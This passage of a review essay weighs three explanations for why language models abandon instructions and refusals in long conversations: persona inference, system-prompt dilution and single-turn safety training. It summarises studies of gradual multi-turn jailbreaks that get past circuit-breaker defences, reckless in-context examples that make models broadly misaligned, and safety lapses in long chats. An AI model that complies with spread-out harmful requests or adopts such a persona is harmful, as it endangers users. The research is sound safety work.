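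The curve may help explain why stated opinions shifted early and then levelled off in the debates that Geng and colleagues ran, without the long quiet stretch in the worked example. That stretch occurs only when the prior odds are very low. On a moral dilemma with two respectable sides, a model might start near even odds, on the steep part of the curve, and the first few arguments would then cause most of the shift.

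The formula fits many things that a model picks up from examples, so a good fit is weaker evidence for a new persona than it looks. The researchers ran the same experiment with sentences from financial news whose labels they had swapped, so that, for instance, good news might count as neutral. The formula again predicted the model's behaviour closely, with a correlation of 0.96, even though a scrambled set of labels isn't a character in any ordinary sense.

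The discount also works against gradual pressure. Taken literally, with α at 0.2, it would reduce the total evidence by about 13% if every example were split into two of half the strength. Every example in the experiment favoured the persona, with no refusals in any context, so the researchers couldn't see whether a refusal counts against the persona, which is the evidence the persona account needs most. The replies were also written in advance, so the model wasn't reading its own concessions.

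### Bad advice that spreads

The persona account's more distinctive prediction is that if a conversation changes a model's character, the change should also show up on subjects that never came up. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that placing a few examples of bad behaviour on one narrow subject in the context can make a model behave badly in general. They explained this as a conflict between staying safe and following the context.

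Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested what in the context produces the effect. They gave a model eight reckless answers about money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions, many of them on different topics such as wishes and philosophy. The same answers appeared either as earlier responses for the model to continue from or as documents for it to consult. Another model scored each reply, and coherent replies that were clearly harmful or hostile counted as broadly misaligned.

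Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave misaligned replies more often when the reckless answers appeared as responses to continue than when they appeared as documents. The difference was 30.0 percentage points for the financial answers and 31.6 points for the sports answers. With documents, less than 1% of replies were misaligned. The gap remained when the researchers dropped every question that touched on money, physical risk, medicine, crime or people in acute distress. For example, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support if it had read the answers as responses to continue. If it had read them as documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

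This is hard to explain without something like a character, because reckless investing has nothing to do with making friends in a new country. The difference between the two versions also makes sense in Bayesian terms. A bad answer is evidence about whoever gave it, which is the writer if it appears in a document and the assistant if it appears in the assistant's turn. But Geng and colleagues found that models' political opinions also moved after long reading, even with the most relevant sentences masked. Reading may shift a model's view of a subject without changing its character.

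Other results from the same study limit the persona account. Liu and colleagues also placed eight reckless answers in a real conversation history, as the model's own previous replies. Without an instruction to carry on in the same manner, at most 4.8% of the replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, which counts against the idea that a model treats its earlier replies as strong evidence about its character. With the instruction, the rate in Gemini rose by roughly 45 percentage points. When the texts to follow were safe ones of the same length, none of the replies were misaligned. The researchers acknowledge that plain instruction-following would also produce this pattern, since a model that follows its examples will behave badly only when the examples are bad.

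In Gemini, the financial effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts because the model refused more often. If the odds simply accumulated with each example, the effect would keep rising or level off at its maximum.

The effect also depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap. It followed bad examples that appeared as its own replies when asked to continue them, but largely ignored the same examples when they appeared as output from a software tool. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. Some developers' models lack whatever lets eight bad answers change a model's apparent character, or their training has suppressed it. Because all eight answers were reckless, the study can't show how a model would respond to a series of small concessions that each look reasonable.

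### Drift with nobody pushing

If a model's replies do feed back into its character, the effect should appear even when no user is trying to persuade it. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, let copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial topics with each other for 20 turns. In the main experiment, one copy argued for a proposition and the other against. In a control, both copies were neutral discussants.

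The researchers mapped each reply to a point in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. When two copies of the same model talked to each other, the conversations began in the same area for every model, then moved to a different region for each. Ko and Geiping call these regions *attractors*, after the states into which a physical system tends to settle. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, began commenting on the conversation itself far more than the other models did. The models also separated when given neutral roles, and repeated runs of selected conversations ended in similar places. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's end points was greater than the typical distance from its own end points to their centre.

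When two different models talked to each other, they influenced each other unequally. On average, their end points were 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partners' regions and Claude Haiku about a quarter of the way, and Claude Haiku's partners started commenting on the conversation too. Nobody had told the models to imitate each other, so how a model changes during a conversation depends partly on its partner.

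Ko and Geiping also cite a more extreme case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. When two copies talked freely, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols, an end point that Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss". One proposed explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more enthusiasm than the other showed.

In the odds calculation, a model that started with odds of 1 to 999 for a mystical character and read its own replies accurately would end up as that character in about one conversation in a thousand. The 90% figure means either that the odds were much higher from the start or that the replies moved the model further than accurate reading would allow. The persona account needs the second explanation, that the model over-reads its replies. Part of the shift may have another source, though, because each copy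 reads the other's replies as messages from a user, and a user's enthusiasm is also evidence for the mystical character.

In Ko and Geiping's study, the models' opinions followed a different pattern from their style. After every turn, the models rated their position on the topic from 1 to 5. Neutral discussants settled at different levels, with Grok 4.1 more supportive of the propositions and Claude Haiku below the midpoint, but they didn't move steadily towards an extreme. When different models argued opposite sides, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models mostly softened towards the middle, while Grok in the supporting role stayed strongly supportive throughout. A model's style can therefore change a lot in a conversation with no persuader while its stated opinions stay moderate, and the user would have to cause any steady movement towards one side of a moral question.

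## The account that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows

A chatbot that follows its developer's instructions closely on the first question may follow them less closely on the fiftieth. According to the dilution account, this happens because the system prompt stays the same length while the text after it grows, so the instructions make up less and less of the model's input. This explanation doesn't require the model to take on a new character.

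### A shrinking share of attention

Today's chatbots run on *transformers*, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which let the model draw on earlier text as it computes the next token. A head gives every token in the context a relevance score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at all those positions. The weight on token j is

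aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

where sⱼ is the token's score and the sum runs over the whole context. Because the weights always add up to 1, one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

In the simplest case, every token gets the same attention score, so a system prompt of P tokens followed by t more tokens receives P / (P + t) of the attention. A 500-token prompt gets 50% in a context of 1,000 tokens, 5% in a context of 10,000 and 0.5% in a context of 100,000.

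Real attention heads weight tokens very unevenly, because they serve to pick out relevant text. If a head scores each prompt token 3 points above each token outside the prompt, each prompt token gets about 20 times as much weight, since exp(3) is about 20.

| Context length (tokens) | Prompt's share, equal scores | Prompt's share, 3 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 51% |
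| 100,000 | 0.5% | 9% |

A fixed preference for the prompt therefore delays the dilution but doesn't stop it. The prompt's share would stay constant only if its scores kept rising as the context grew. The formula allows a model to learn this, so experiments are needed to determine whether dilution happens in practice.

The arithmetic also suggests that a short conversation dilutes the prompt only mildly, and that the big losses come in conversations many times longer. If the advice app's system prompt has 500 tokens and each user message and each reply has 80, the prompt's uniform share is 86% when the first user asks her blunt question and 56% when the second user makes the same claim in her third message.

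### Eight rounds between two chatbots

The hypothesis comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of the same chatbot its own system prompt and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. They drew the prompts from a set of 100, which covered the language of the replies, their format, the model's character, facts to remember and multiple-choice answers. One prompt told the model always to reply in French.

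To measure obedience at a given round, the researchers replaced that round's user message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the model answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating the probability that it was in French. The researchers kept the test question out of the ongoing conversation, so it didn't affect the drift they were measuring.

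Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt more consistently but still lost about 10% of its score. The LLaMA model also began to follow the instructions given to its partner, another copy of the same model, which it could infer only from the partner's messages. Dilution can explain why a model stops following an instruction to speak French, but not why it starts to sound as joyful as its partner. The persona account explains the second change, because the partner's messages are evidence about the kind of conversation under way.

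The researchers then examined attention in one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B across 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had attended equally to every token, this share would have declined smoothly with each new token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation based on a simplified transformer, in which text the model generates stays within a narrow region of its activation space, close to the prompt, while a user's words can point in new directions and widen that region.

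If the drop occurs at the boundaries between turns, six short turns would weaken a prompt more than one message of the same total length, and dilution would help explain the effect of gradual pressure in particular. But the evidence for this comes from a single attention head in a model that is now several generations old, and the drift was measured in a different model. Li and colleagues describe the link between attention and drift as a hypothesis, because they observed only that the two happen together.

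Their remedy, *split-softmax*, tests the link more directly. If π is the prompt's share of a head's attention, the method replaces it with

π′ = πᵏ

where k lies between 0 and 1, and shrinks the weights on everything else to make room. With k at 0.5, a share of 5% becomes 22%. A smaller k gives a stronger push. On LLaMA2-chat-70B, in conversations of 16 turns, this kept the model closer to its instructions, but at a price: the harder the push, the worse the model did on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For a given loss on the exam, split-softmax did as well as or better than two alternatives, which were repeating the system prompt before user messages and amplifying the difference the prompt makes to each predicted word. Repetition worked better late in the conversation and split-softmax worked better early on.

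LLaMA2-7B gave its system prompt a larger share of attention after training on human feedback than before, though the share still decayed. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that recent models follow a constraint less and less reliably over 50 turns, even when it is the only one and is given in the first turn. When constraints arrived or changed at random points, accuracy fell by 27% on average between the first turn and the last. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, declined considerably. The decline is well established, but its cause is still uncertain, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) lists attention decay as a hypothesised contributor.

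### How fast the trace of a prompt fades

A drop in obedience could have many causes, and a better test would follow the prompt's effect inside the model. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, does this with a simple comparison. The model reads two different prompts, each followed by the same passage of human writing. Since the later text is identical, any remaining difference between the two sets of activations must come from the prompts. (The title refers to the idea in physics that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it.)

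The difference shrank roughly as a power of the distance from the prompt:

difference ∝ t^(−α)

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt ended. Uniform attention with nothing else going on gives an α of 1. Beyond the first layers, trained models had an α of about 0.55 to 0.7. At 0.6, a passage ten times longer leaves about a quarter of the difference. The rate hardly depended on how different the prompts were. In the last layer measured of one trained model, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed by one word. By extension, a more emphatic system prompt might start with a larger effect and lose it just as fast.

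Untrained networks forgot more slowly, with an α of 0.2 to 0.5. In these networks, information about the prompt persists mainly because later tokens absorb some of it and still later tokens read it from them. Training weakened this process within roughly the first billion tokens. Trained models also forgot the prompt faster when the passage was coherent than when its sentences were in random order, perhaps because coherent text contains more that is worth attending to. So forgetting seems to depend on a conversation's content as well as its length.

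The theorem supplies an upper limit on the difference in a model's final layer,

difference ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where P is the prompt's length, L the number of layers and C a constant set by the weights. For large t the division by t wins, and the difference goes to zero. The proof covers the common design in which each block rescales its input before using it. It needs attention scores that stay within fixed limits, which that design guarantees, and rescaled activations that never come too close to zero, which Xiang checked on the texts in the study but couldn't prove in general. It doesn't cover models that look only at a sliding window of recent text, or models whose scores grow with the length of the context. Such growth is exactly what the earlier arithmetic says would keep a prompt's share from falling.

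For a trained model, though, the limit is useful only when t is much larger than P · exp(Δ), where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a head assigns. In the early layers of one small model, the typical gap was about 17. For a 30-token prompt, that makes P · exp(Δ) several hundred million tokens, far more than any conversation. The theorem explains why a prompt's effect must eventually fade, but the evidence that it fades at ordinary lengths comes only from measurements on small models, of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, that had not been trained as chatbots.

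The theorem and the measurements both hold the later text fixed, but in real conversations that text can change with the prompt. When Xiang let models write their own continuations, a classifier reading only a short stretch of text around 512 tokens in could no longer detect the prompt's details, wording or genre. It could still identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for one model and 84% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. The prompt had led the model to start in French, and French text tends to continue in French. Similarly, a frank system prompt could keep influencing the conversation through frank early replies after its direct effect had faded. An early concession would persist in the same way, which is one reason dilution is hard to separate from the other accounts in a real conversation.

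### Restoring the lost attention

If dilution causes the forgetting, cancelling the dilution should stop it. Xiang gave the prompt tokens' attention scores a bonus that grew with the logarithm of the context's length, which is the growth needed to cancel dilution when attention is uniform. In the untrained version of Pythia-160m, a small open model, this nearly eliminated the decay, and α in the last layer measured fell from 0.35 to 0.06. In the trained version, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25.

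Any large change to a model's attention might disturb its activations, so the experiment included a placebo that gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch at the start of the later text. The table shows the trained model's results for bonuses of different strengths. Higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well.

| Strength | α, bonus on prompt | Perplexity | α, placebo | Perplexity |
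|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | baseline | 0.65 | baseline |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

The attention bonus on the prompt preserved the prompt's trace much better than the placebo did, which is good evidence that lost attention causes the fading in this model. The placebo also had some effect, probably because the text right after the prompt had already absorbed some of the prompt's information. A stronger bonus, tuned separately for every head, fully reversed the decay but raised perplexity by at least 140%, so the model was no longer working normally.

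The bonus also improved obedience in models that do follow instructions. Told to answer only in French, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct stayed in French throughout a long reply 31% of the time without the bonus and 94% with it. In eight-turn conversations with a user writing in English, a slightly larger model stayed in French throughout 78% of conversations without the bonus and 91% with the stronger of two bonus settings, but with only 32 conversations in each condition, this difference could easily be chance. As a side effect, the bonus made the model more likely to start talking about the instruction itself in long single replies.

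A constant bonus, which didn't grow with the context, worked about as well in the conversations, so the success of the remedy is weaker evidence about the cause, as is the success of split-softmax. Increasing an instruction's influence may make a model more obedient whatever had made it lapse. Xiang also found that raw attention weights are a poor guide to influence, because trained heads often put a lot of weight on the first token, whatever it is, and that weight carries hardly any information about the prompt. A falling share of attention in a single head, as in the LLaMA measurements, could therefore overstate or understate how much influence the prompt has lost.

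### Lengthening the context with neutral text

The cleanest test of the dilution account is to lengthen the conversation with irrelevant text. If a model's refusals weaken because its instructions lose influence as the context grows, this text should weaken them as much as an equally long argument does.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested this with four models working as agents. They gave the models harmful tasks from an existing benchmark, such as fraud and disinformation, along with harmless tasks for comparison. The tools were simulated, so the models' actions had no real effects. The researchers added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, which consisted of random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks.

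Refusals didn't move in any one direction:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks with no padding and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell. The paper's summary puts the end point at about 10%, while its results section describes a fall by half.
- GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout, though its limit was 150,000 tokens.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed fairly steady, with a slight dip at moderate lengths and a jump near the limit of its context.

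Grok's fall in refusals is weak evidence for the erosion that the dilution account describes, because the model also lost the ability to do harmless tasks. Its score on those collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000. Its score for carrying out harmful tasks also dropped sharply, so it was refusing less without complying more effectively. GPT-4.1-nano refused more as it lost ability, and its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

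The position of the padding also mattered. In the main experiment it followed the task description, which pushed both the task and the system prompt far back in the context. Placing it between the system prompt and the task hurt performance less in the two models compared. The system prompt is equally far from the start of the reply in both arrangements, so that distance can't explain the difference. The kind of padding had an effect too, at least for GPT-4.1-nano, which did best with fiction and worst with descriptions of other tasks, even though the simple arithmetic gives the same result for all four kinds.

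These experiments don't test this account cleanly, because models refuse harmful tasks mainly as a result of training. The experiments didn't test whether a particular rule in the system prompt lost influence, and they didn't measure the models' opinions. They do show that length alone can change refusals a great deal, in either direction, while damaging much else. They give no sign that length alone makes models steadily more likely to comply.

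### What remains when a prompt fades

In a longer and more natural test, the fading influence of a system prompt made models safer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models system prompts that told them to play one of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. They built conversations of more than 100 rounds, cut them off at ten points, and asked the model the same test questions at each one.

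At first, models playing a character were more willing to answer dangerous questions than the same models without one. As the conversations went on, the characters faded and the models refused dangerous questions more often, approaching the refusal rate of the model with no system prompt. When Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, was asked about hurting someone at the start of a conversation, it answered in character, but it refused the same question after 102 rounds. By the end, there were also 41% fewer phrase patterns distinguishing answers given with a character from those given without one. Every model's longest conversation fit within its context window, so these changes did not come from earlier text dropping out.

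Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that accumulating text dilutes the persona description until the model's trained habits take over. If so, the model moves towards the behaviour it would show with no system prompt as the conversation grows. It becomes stricter if the prompt loosened its standards, and looser if the prompt tightened them, like the advice app's instruction against encouraging deceit.

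This makes the account easy to check in the case of lying to a friend. A researcher could delete the system prompt and put the user's general claim to the model in a fresh conversation. If the model still disagrees, the fading of the prompt can't explain why it agreed at the sixth turn, because the model disagrees even without the prompt. Many models would probably still disagree, since their developers train them to value honesty.

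Some of the results don't fit pure dilution. The characters faded faster when users brought ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip, than when they interviewed the model about itself, even after the researchers controlled for the amount of text. In the interviews, the models also became more likely to refuse harmless questions. The characters had refused too many of those from the start, so fading should have lowered that rate towards the default.

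### Length without drift, and drift without a prompt

The dilution account predicts weakening in any long conversation, whatever the topic, but several results already described don't show it. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues ran, models without a system prompt drifted in therapy-like and philosophical talk but stayed close to the assistant persona in coding. Because these models had no system prompt, the coding conversations can't show that a prompt keeps its influence, but they do show that length alone isn't enough to move a model's character. Fictional characters also fade faster during ordinary tasks, and together these results suggest that practical requests pull a model towards the assistant persona, whatever persona it has at the time.

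The account also doesn't explain the direction in which models' views move. The models that Geng and colleagues tested moved towards the politics of the texts they read, whereas a fading system prompt would have moved them the same way whichever side the texts took. The experiment by Dutta and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the account. Qwen 3.5 4B gave in more often to spread-out pressure, even though uniform attention would have given any early instruction the same share in both versions. The drop in attention between turns might explain this result, but that would need much better evidence than 12 conversations and one attention head.

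Measurements of drift over time are harder to interpret. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared models turn by turn with a reference model and found that the gap fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing throughout the conversation. This is evidence against an account in which errors accumulate without limit, but it doesn't rule out one in which the prompt gradually loses influence to the model's training. Even though the prompt's share of the context keeps falling, once the prompt has lost nearly all its influence, the model should settle at its default behaviour and the gap should stop growing.

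Diluted attention can weaken only what is in the context, which is the account's most basic limit. A value that training has built into the weights is not in the context, and it applies equally at the first token and the hundred-thousandth. Dilution is a concern for a developer who relies on the system prompt for a safety rule. It explains much less about why a model would give up a value it holds without any prompt, which is what people usually mean when they say a long conversation wore a model down.

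### Prompt and persona fading together

A defender of the dilution account can reply that it is compatible with the persona account. On the persona account, the system prompt is evidence about which character is replying, and usually the first and clearest evidence the model gets. If the prompt's influence fades, the rest of the conversation determines which character replies.

The earlier odds calculation shows how much this could matter. The model started at odds of 1 to 999 for the compliant persona, and ten turns that each doubled the odds raised the probability to about 50%. Suppose that a system prompt telling the model to be frank divides the odds by 16 at full strength. If the prompt keeps its full strength, the ten turns bring the odds only to 64 to 999, a probability of 6%. If it loses half of its strength on the logarithmic scale, it divides the odds by 4, and the probability is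 20%. If it loses all of its strength, the probability is again about 50%. The user's messages are the same in all three cases, so the differences come only from how much influence the prompt has lost.

This combination accounts for more of the evidence than dilution alone. It explains why the LLaMA model both dropped its own instruction and adopted its partner's, and why drift has a direction, which comes from the conversation. But it makes dilution a secondary cause, because everything that moves the model towards a particular opinion comes from the persona side. The prompt's loss of influence only affects how quickly that happens.

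The combined version can still be tested. With no system prompt, gradual pressure should work about as fast with or without a long stretch of neutral text before it. With a strict system prompt, the neutral text should make the pressure work sooner. If it made no difference in the strict-prompt case, the prompt would have kept its influence as the conversation grew, and the shift would have to come from what the user and the model said to each other.

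## The account that refusal was trained on isolated requests

A refusal that training has built into a model's weights doesn't fade as the context grows, yet models abandon such refusals in long conversations too. According to the training-gap account, this happens because refusal training mostly uses harmful requests made in a single message, and rarely includes harm that builds up over several messages, each innocent by itself. On this view, the model's values don't change during the conversation, but it fails to recognise a case that it would have refused if someone had described it plainly.

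### What the training data contain

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in multi-turn conversations, trains models on 400 harmful requests. Each is a single message with a safe reply to favour and a bad reply to avoid. The safe replies include only 222 different refusals, and their median length is 14 words. The researchers note that the data do not establish the link they assume between these requests and long conversations. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) describes existing safety datasets for models that handle both images and text as single-turn too.

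Such data leave open which rule a model should learn. Let h be a score for how harmful a text looks and θ the level above which the model refuses. One rule that fits the data is

refuse if h(mₙ) > θ

where mₙ is the user's latest message. Another is

refuse if h(m₁, r₁, m₂, r₂, …, mₙ) > θ

which scores the whole conversation, including the model's replies r. When every training example consists of one message, the latest message is the whole conversation, so the two rules agree on all of them. They come apart only in longer conversations, which the training never showed. No real model follows either formula exactly, but the closer it is to the first, the more easily a user can spread a harmful request over several messages.

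A pharmacist who checks the dose on each prescription but never compares it with the patient's other prescriptions will approve two drugs that are dangerous together. The other prescriptions are on file, just as the earlier turns are in the model's context, but the check doesn't use them.

The harmless requests in the training data make the problem worse, because the model has learned to help with them and most messages in a gradual conversation look similar.

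### Where the idea came from

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named this idea *mismatched generalization* in *Jailbroken*. They pointed out that a model first learns from an enormous and varied body of text, while safety training uses a much smaller and narrower one. The model therefore acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. When a harmful request draws on one of these abilities, the model can follow it but hasn't learned to refuse it.

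Their clearest example was a text encoding that large models had learned in general training. The 2023 model Claude v1.3 refused a request in plain English but complied when the same request was encoded. The encoded request was just as harmful, and nobody had argued with the model to change its answer.

Wei and colleagues distinguished this from a second kind of failure, *competing objectives*, in which the training to be helpful and the training to be safe pull in opposite directions. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tested against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. This work concerned single prompts, but it extends naturally to long conversations, because a model that can follow a reference to something said ten turns earlier can receive a harmful request that no single message spells out. Wei and colleagues also predicted that making models larger wouldn't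 help, and might hurt, unless safety training broadened along with the models' abilities. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the idea on newer models by combining techniques that fail individually.

### The same reply, read with and without its history

If the account is right, a model's activations should reflect the harm in a blunt request but not in a gradual conversation. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for this in Llama 3 8B and in a copy of it defended with *circuit breakers*. This method retrains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's, which usually stops a harmful reply or turns it into nonsense.

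The defence works well against single-message attacks. Its inventors reported that it cut the average success rate of unfamiliar ones to 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues then tested the original and defended models with an automated attacker that pursued ten harmful goals, all of which the models refused when asked directly. The attacker escalated gradually over at most ten turns and succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the original model and 54.2% on the defended one.

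The 3.8% and the 54.2% come from different tests, and the second favoured the attacker, who could back up and try another message up to ten times in each attempt. A language model judged which attempts had succeeded, and the researchers found that its judgments didn't always match their criteria. Still, when both models faced the same attacker, the defence lowered the success rate of gradual attacks by only ten percentage points.

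To see why, the researchers trained a probe for each model on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with one request and one reply. The probes labelled activations from single exchanges correctly 99.7% of the time for the original model and 99.9% for the defended one. These scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers describe splitting the data at random by token, which would put pieces of the same reply in both the training and test sets.

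They then applied the probes to five successful gradual conversations. They kept the model's final reply word for word the same and varied how much of the conversation came before it:

share(k) = tokens of the final reply that the probe labels harmful ÷ all tokens of the final reply

Here k is the number of most recent exchanges in the context, so k = 1 means the last message and reply alone. In both models the share tended to fall as k grew, usually with a sharp drop between k = 1 and k = 2. With the full history, the activations on the final reply lay closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the history with the blunt request, the activations on the same reply looked much more harmful.

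Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this may explain gradual attacks. No message is openly harmful, so the model's activations stay in the harmless region and it complies, and the next message builds on its reply. A model following the first of the two rules would behave similarly.

The share may have fallen for a less interesting reason. The probes were trained only on exchanges with nothing before them, so any earlier text might shift the activations enough to make the probes' labels unreliable. Putting neutral small talk before the final exchange would have tested this, but none of the study's comparisons did so. The researchers acknowledge that they can't be sure the probes detect harmfulness rather than some other difference between the two kinds of text. The model also eventually complied in all five conversations, so it's unknown whether the share falls when the model refuses. The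 evidence comes from one model family, which is now several generations old.

### Whether it matters who wrote the earlier turns

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two ways in which the model's own replies might contribute. In the first test, they removed the labels marking the model's turns and gave it the whole history as a single user message. The share of the final reply that looked harmful was nearly identical with or without the labels, and the model generally still gave a harmful reply. They concluded that text in the model's own turns has no special influence compared with the same text in a user's message.

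This result rules out the simplest version of the training-gap account, in which refusal works on first messages and fails on later ones. If that were true, packing the history into a first message should have restored refusal. These models lacked training on harmful requests surrounded by a lot of innocent context, and the number of turns seems to have mattered little. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that gradualness itself moves a model, though the single message did contain the model's earlier replies, which someone making an abrupt request wouldn't have.

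In the second test, the researchers hid the model's earlier replies while it processed the final one. In some conversations the share that looked harmful went up, so the earlier replies had been making the final one look more innocent. In others, hiding them made much less difference, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages were mainly responsible for the effect there. Five conversations are too few to show which pattern is typical. The test measured how the model's activations register a reply that already exists, not whether the model would have refused to write it without seeing its earlier replies.

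### Harm that shows up inside but doesn't lead to refusal

A newer study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), reaches a conclusion that looks like the opposite. Husieva and Alvarez ran three gradual attack methods against Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and generated harmless conversations for comparison. They measured activations at the end of the user's message, before the model began its reply, and computed a direction for harmfulness by subtracting the average activation in harmless cases from the average in harmful ones.

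Husieva and Alvarez measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC rose from the early turns of a conversation to the late ones. It was generally highest when the model had the full conversation in its context, and lower when the researchers removed the history or put it all into one message. They conclude that the internal signal of harm gets clearer while the model goes on complying, so gradual attacks don't work by suppressing that signal.

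The two studies may disagree partly because Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the tokens of the reply, while Husieva and Alvarez measured the end of the message before it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also built their probes from single exchanges, whereas Husieva and Alvarez found their most reliable direction using the final turns of long conversations. A direction computed from single requests was less steady, especially in the earlier layers. A long conversation may therefore carry a signal of harm that a detector trained on single requests partly misses, and refusal trained on single requests might miss it for the same reason.

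A high AUROC does not prove, though, that the model has recognised the harm. The researchers knew which conversations were harmful and looked for whatever separated them, and a model does not necessarily use all the information in its activations. They also suggest that the signal may grow simply because later messages state the harmful purpose more openly.

The study also compared the harmfulness direction with a second one, computed from the difference between successful and failed attacks. The two were only weakly aligned. If the second direction tracks refusal, which is a rough assumption, these models can represent harm without refusing. The study is correlational, so it doesn't establish what causes the models to comply.

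This leaves two versions of the training-gap account. Either the model fails to recognise the harm, or it recognises the harm but was trained to refuse harmful requests only when they were isolated. Both versions predict that training on whole conversations should help, but they differ on whether the model's values have changed. A model that misses the harm has made a factual error. It's harder to say this of a model that recognises the harm and helps anyway, although lacking a habit of refusal is still different from having a new opinion about what is acceptable.

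### What developers say about long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, the company wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", though the weights stay fixed. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly gives a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

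That example doesn't fit the recognition version of the account very well. The user stated the danger openly near the start, rather than spreading it across innocent messages, and the model responded correctly. The system prompt's weakening influence or a drift into the role of close confidant would explain the case at least as easily, and the statement doesn't give a cause.

Anthropic publishes separate results for single messages and whole conversations. In the conversation tests, its experts describe a simulated user's aims and tactics, another Claude model plays that user, and the tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. The table gives results on suicide and self-harm without a system prompt. The first three rows come from an Anthropic post about protecting users, which covers models up to November 2025. The rest come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus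 5, the report that accompanied the model in July 2026.

| Model | Single messages (%) | Whole conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.28 | 61 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28 | 69 |

Anthropic revises these tests between releases, so the later models are not necessarily worse than Opus 4.5. Within each set of tests, the models have nearly the same single-message scores but differ more in their conversation scores. Mythos 5 scored best on single messages and worst on conversations, although its conversation score had a margin of error of 14 points either way. Testing only single messages would have revealed almost nothing about how these models differ in conversation.

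As with the simulated patients, though, a long conversation gives a model more chances to fail. Suppose that a conversation has ten replies and that each is as reliable as Opus 5's answer to a single message. The chance of getting through all ten is

0.9928¹⁰ ≈ 0.93

which is well above 69%. At that reliability, a conversation would need about 51 replies for the pass rate to fall so low. So the extra opportunities to fail probably don't explain the whole gap. Some of the rest may come from stricter marking. In the 2025 tests, for instance, a model could lose marks for being overbearing or for refusing too much, and neither is the failure that the training-gap account describes.

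On child safety, Opus 5 also did worse in conversations, scoring 100% on single messages and 86% on conversations. Here Anthropic's reviewers describe something close to a failure to recognize bad intent. The model tended to accept innocent framings, especially in longer conversations, and gave too much detail when the user's intent was ambiguous. It refused once bad intent became clearer in later turns.

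Opus 5 runs with a system prompt on Anthropic's consumer site, where its conversation scores were 90% on suicide and self-harm and 99% on child safety. An instruction at the start of the context evidently still had some effect at the end of these conversations, which limits how much it could have been diluted. The consumer site also differed in that the model always reasons before replying there, while the other results mix answers with and without reasoning.

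### Whether training on conversations closes the gap

Developers can test the training-gap account. If models fail in long conversations because their training contained only isolated requests, adding long conversations to the training should fix the problem.

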